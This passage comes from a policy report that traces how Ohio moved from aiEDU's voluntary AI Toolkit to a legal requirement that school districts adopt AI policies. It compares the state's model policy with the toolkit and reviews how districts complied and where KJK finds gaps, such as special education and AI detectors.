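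That account is aiEDU's own, and it includes no data on what changed in classrooms. Even the number of participants may reflect the funding more than the model. Bethel-Tate Local Schools, another Ohio district, won $30,000 from TechCred to train 15 teachers with a different provider, AI OWL, at $2,000 each. An employer can claim at most $30,000 in one funding period, according to Ohio State University's page on the program, which is enough for exactly 15 people at that price. The page also lists a maximum of $1,000 per credential, below Bethel-Tate's price, so a district that wanted to copy Copley-Fairlawn under those terms would need a cheaper course or money of its own.

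No one appears to have independently evaluated the Copley-Fairlawn training. aiEDU surveys educators in its programs nationwide, and in early 2026 they rated their satisfaction at 4.45 out of 5. A satisfaction survey can't establish whether teachers who volunteer for a course and enjoy it teach better afterward, though they may well do so.

The nearest independent figures are national. The research organization RAND found that 48 percent of US school districts had trained teachers on AI by fall 2024, up from 23 percent a year earlier, Education Week reported in July 2025. RAND expected nearly three-quarters to have done so by fall 2025. With training spreading that fast nationally, some Ohio districts would surely have trained their teachers without the AI Toolkit.

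## How did a voluntary toolkit lead to a legal requirement?

Ohio went from a voluntary guide for schools to a legal requirement in less than a year and a half. Husted followed the AI Toolkit by convening the AI in Education Coalition, a group of educators, businesses, nonprofits and state officials. The coalition wrote a statewide strategy that recommended local AI policies, and DeWine's administration then proposed making them compulsory.

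### The coalition's strategy

The coalition wanted every district to form an AI workgroup, adopt an AI policy and train its staff to use AI in class. According to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's model policy, *AI in Education* (2025), the coalition also listed what a district's policy should cover, including permitted uses for students and staff, the protection of personal data, and a process for evaluating vendors' tools.

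This was a change from the AI Toolkit, since one of aiEDU's premises had been that a formal policy is sometimes the wrong approach. The Department's summaries of the strategy give no reason for the change.

The coalition also had recommendations for the state and its universities. According to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, it wanted AI literacy in teacher preparation programs and AI in Ohio's Learning Standards, which set out what students should know in each grade. Government Technology's *Ohio's School AI Policy Expected to Evolve With Technology* reports that the state still had no learning standards for AI in January 2026. Telling districts to write a policy costs the state far less than rewriting its standards, which may be partly why the policy came first.

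The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce gives two dates for the strategy's release. Its *AI in Education Resources* page gives May 2024, while the model policy and the press release issued with it (Ohio Department of Education and Workforce, 2025) give November 2024. November is almost certainly right, because the Department told schools about the launch on December 3, 2024, which would have been very late for a document released in May. The Department last edited the resources page on December 30, 2025, the same day it issued the press release. Perhaps the coalition did much of its work in May.

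### aiEDU's second toolkit

Around the same time, aiEDU worked with the Ohio Educational Service Center Association on a second guide to writing AI policy, the Ohio AI Policy Development Toolkit. aiEDU said it had recognized "that districts needed more than high-level guidance", which is a fair criticism of its first attempt.

This is probably the "updated AI Toolkit and Policy Development Protocol" announced in aiEDU's *Ohio spotlight*. The announcement is undated but probably from late 2024, since aiEDU mentions Husted's strategy in it and refers to 2025 as still to come. The new guide includes acceptable-use policies, guidelines on academic integrity and data privacy, and worksheets and templates for districts to adapt.

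aiEDU and the association also held 27 trainings around the state for district administrators and, in aiEDU's words, "leaders connected to every district in Ohio". The wording needs some care. An educational service center works with many districts, so one of its employees is "connected" to all of them, and the phrase does not mean that every district sent somebody. aiEDU gives neither attendance figures nor dates, which makes it hard to know how many of the trainings came before the law. They were still probably the most direct route by which aiEDU's advice reached the people who would have to write policies.

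### House Bill 96

The requirement came from the governor's budget, House Bill 96, not from the House or Senate, although both had to pass it. The Legislative Service Commission, which drafts and analyzes bills for Ohio's legislature, summarized the bill as introduced, before either chamber had changed it. That summary already includes both parts of the eventual law: a model policy from the Department by December 31, 2025, and local policies by July 1, 2026.

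DeWine signed the budget in mid-2025, after Jim Tressel had replaced Husted as lieutenant governor. It is unclear how much personal interest DeWine took in the requirement or in the AI Toolkit.

The governor's version would have let the Department collect data from schools on their use of AI. An amendment to the Senate-passed bill deleted that permission, according to the Legislative Service Commission's *Artificial intelligence policies*, and the final law does not include it. The Dayton Daily News mistakenly reported that legislators had directed the Department to collect such data. Even the governor's version would only have allowed it.

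Senator Andrew Brenner, the Republican who chairs the Senate Education Committee, explained the requirement to the newspaper, saying that he and many colleagues felt it was time for schools to decide how to use AI in the classroom. Brenner uses AI himself and believes that students and teachers do too. He wanted them to use it ethically and productively, and thought a local policy, together with a state model, would help.

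This is a sensible argument for having a policy but a weaker one for requiring it, because a board that adopts a template to meet a deadline hasn't decided very much. The better argument for a requirement is that many districts still had no policy on AI more than a year after the toolkit's launch, as the Dayton Daily News found when it reviewed local board policies in 2025. Franklin, Bellbrook, New Lebanon, Tipp City, Beavercreek, Xenia, Oakwood and Northmont had policies. Dayton Public Schools did not, though it had recently authorized buying AI tools for a new alternative school. Kenna Haycox of the Ohio School Boards Association, which offers its members a ready-written AI policy, saw "no real trend" toward adopting one or not.

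### What section 3301.24 requires

Section 3301.24 of the Ohio Revised Code, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2025), took effect on September 30, 2025, and consists of two short paragraphs. Division (A) required the Department to develop a model policy by the end of 2025. Division (B) required each school district, community school (Ohio's name for a charter school) and STEM school to "adopt a policy on the use of artificial intelligence" by July 1, 2026, and allowed them to adopt the Department's.

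The section's only instruction about content is in division (A), which required the Department's model policy to address appropriate use of AI by students and staff for educational purposes. Each district must have a policy but can decide what it says. The section doesn't require anyone to use or teach AI. A board could leave AI use to teachers' discretion, as Worthington did in February 2025, or require express permission, as Upper Arlington does in its student handbook. It could presumably ban AI altogether. The section sets no penalty for missing the deadline and doesn't require districts to send their policies to the state.

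Legislators could have been stricter. In the same budget, they required districts to adopt a cellphone policy and specified its main rule, that students may not use phones during the instructional day, with some exceptions.

The law lets a district write its own AI policy without aligning it to the Department's model, but some accounts say otherwise. Government Technology's *New Ohio Law Requires Policies for AI and Cellphones in Schools* says a district could write its own policy "as long as it's aligned with the model". aiEDU likewise describes the alternative to the state's text as a local policy "aligned to it". A superintendent who believed these accounts might have rejected a good local policy because it differed from the Department's.

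### How much of the toolkit is in the model policy?

The Department released its model policy on December 30, 2025, a day before it was due. It is five pages long, including background, with blanks for the district's name. Under the policy, students may use AI for help such as brainstorming or feedback, but AI-generated work "must not replace student work". Teachers explain what is acceptable for each assignment, and they may not require a tool that the district cannot provide. The policy prohibits tools that the district has not approved.

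The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce calls the AI Toolkit "a foundation" of this policy. aiEDU claims that its toolkit also "helped lay critical groundwork" for the law itself, and that its material closely matches what the legislation intended. Almost any AI toolkit could fit that description, because the law requires only a policy, so comparing the toolkit with the policy is more informative.

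| | AI Toolkit (2024) | Model policy (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Values | The district identifies its own before it considers AI | Ready-made: AI should be safe, responsible and human-centered; tools must also fit the district's values |
| People | Superintendent's staff first, teachers from step 4, parents at step 5 | A standing workgroup of teachers, other staff, board members, students, businesses and colleges |
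| Policy text | A method for writing it, with one rule drafted as an example | Complete wording |
| Choosing a tool | Rules that rest on evidence about whether the tool meets the district's principles | Checks on privacy, security, fit with goals, accessibility and cost |
| Review | Collect feedback, monitor and revise | Review "often", including for effects on learning |

The shared values and the periodic review carry over, but almost any guide to AI in schools recommends them. The Department improved on the toolkit's approach to participation by giving students, board members and special education staff places in the workgroup. Parents still have none, although districts are supposed to keep them informed and give them chances to comment. Some of this is weaker than press accounts suggest. Government Technology reported in January that schools must warn parents about unsupervised use of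 AI, but the Department wrote only that schools "may" provide educational resources on the subject.

The model policy's largest omission from aiEDU's method is the demand for evidence in step 4. A district that follows the policy would check an AI diagnostic tool's data security, accessibility, price and fit with the district's goals, but could buy the tool without asking how often it misdiagnoses people.

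Good evidence is scarce, but the Department could at least have added a sentence to the template telling districts that adopted it to ask for the results of any trials the vendors have run.

The model's footnotes show that the Department also took its definition of AI from federal law, its definition of generative AI from an Ohio administrative rule, and its definition of an AI tool from the school boards association's sample policy. The definition of generative AI is a little narrow, since it covers only "internet-based" programs that use large language models. A chatbot running entirely on a student's laptop would seem to fall outside it, though the broader term "AI tool" should cover that case.

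The model policy draws more on the coalition's strategy than on the AI Toolkit. Nearly every item on the coalition's list has a matching passage in the policy, and the item on learning objectives and assessment appears in almost the same words. The toolkit's influence on the text seems to have been mostly indirect. Husted built the coalition on the toolkit, the coalition recommended policies, and the Department turned those recommendations into clauses. It is less clear how much the toolkit contributed to the decision to legislate. DeWine's administration might have made the same proposal without it, because AI use was spreading and local rules varied.

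### The "first state" claim

In 2024, the year before House Bill 96, Tennessee passed a law requiring schools to have AI policies. WHIO's headline at the start of the new school year, *Ohio becomes first state to require AI policies in public schools* (2026), was therefore wrong. A year earlier, Axios' *Ohio schools must set AI policies by mid-2026* had called Ohio "one of the first states" to do this and noted Tennessee's mandate.

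*Ohio’s July 1, 2026 School AI Policy Deadline* (2026), by the law firm KJK, claims more narrowly that Ohio was the first state to turn AI guidance "from a suggestion into a statutory duty". That could be true if Tennessee had no guidance before its law, but the distinction would be rather technical, and Tennessee's school boards still came under a mandate earlier.

### What districts did

At Columbus City Schools, a large district, chief information officer Christopher Lockhart told a meeting in June 2025 that the district needed flexible guidelines to avoid "handcuffing ourselves" as AI changed and spread into other software, Axios reported. The board adopted an AI policy on March 31, 2026, three months before the deadline. According to KJK, the district made Microsoft Copilot its main AI service and has no agreement that would allow student data to be used with the consumer version of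 ChatGPT.

Other districts waited longer. The board of Beaver Local, a district in eastern Ohio, discussed the new rules on AI and cybersecurity at its regular June meeting, according to Morning Journal's *Beaver Local school board discusses requirements on AI, cybersecurity* (2026). The schedule was tight because most Ohio boards, by custom, read a proposed policy at two meetings before they vote, although state law doesn't require this.

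Haq (2026), in *How are central Ohio school districts implementing the state's AI policy requirement?*, reported for the public broadcaster WOSU that by late September, districts in central Ohio were each carrying out the requirement in their own way. There seems to be no statewide count of compliance, so it is not known how many districts met the deadline or how many simply filled in their name on the Department's template. The data clause that legislators deleted might have helped, although it concerned schools' use of AI and did not mention their policies.

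### Gaps for districts that adopt the template

KJK accepts that a district can comply with the law by adopting the model word for word, but warns that this still leaves the district exposed in other areas, above all in special education. The firm sells reviews of AI policies, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but the court case it relies on is serious.

In *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers Ohio ruled for a dyslexic student from Tennessee who had graduated with a 3.4 grade point average. To write a paper, he dictated the topic into speech-to-text software, pasted it into an AI program such as ChatGPT, and ran the result through Grammarly, a writing assistant. The court found that accommodations like these had hidden his inability to read instead of teaching him to. It affirmed that the school system had denied him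 the "free appropriate public education" that federal law guarantees to students with disabilities.

The ruling doesn't forbid AI as an aid. KJK concludes that the team responsible for a student's special education plan should choose AI tools deliberately and record whether the student's own skills are improving. The Department's model doesn't address this, though it includes special education staff in the workgroup and suggests that districts review their special education policies.

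KJK is right about the omission, though a general AI policy may not be the best place to fix it. Federal law requires schools to teach dyslexic students to read, whatever policy the board adopts, and the important decisions are in each student's plan. Still, the Department could easily have added a sentence telling teachers that fluent AI-assisted essays are not proof of progress, since good grades might stop a teacher from looking further.

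The firm also objects that the model policy has no rule on AI detectors. It cites a 2023 study led by Stanford researchers in which detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61 percent of English-test essays by non-native speakers. That figure may be out of date because detectors have changed. But a district that adopts the model policy still has to decide whether a detector's score can justify punishing a student.

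KJK's complaint about student data is less convincing. KJK worries that a teacher might paste a student's special education plan into a free chatbot, but the model policy already bans unapproved tools and requires vendors to obey privacy law. It does lack contract language, such as a ban on training AI with the district's data.

Districts can fix these gaps at any time, but a board must vote in open session to amend a policy, just as it did to adopt one. Chris Woolard, the Department's chief integration officer, said in January that the Department also expects to keep revising its own text, according to Government Technology. A district that copied the first version will not get the changes automatically, and section 3301.24 does not require its board to review the policy again.
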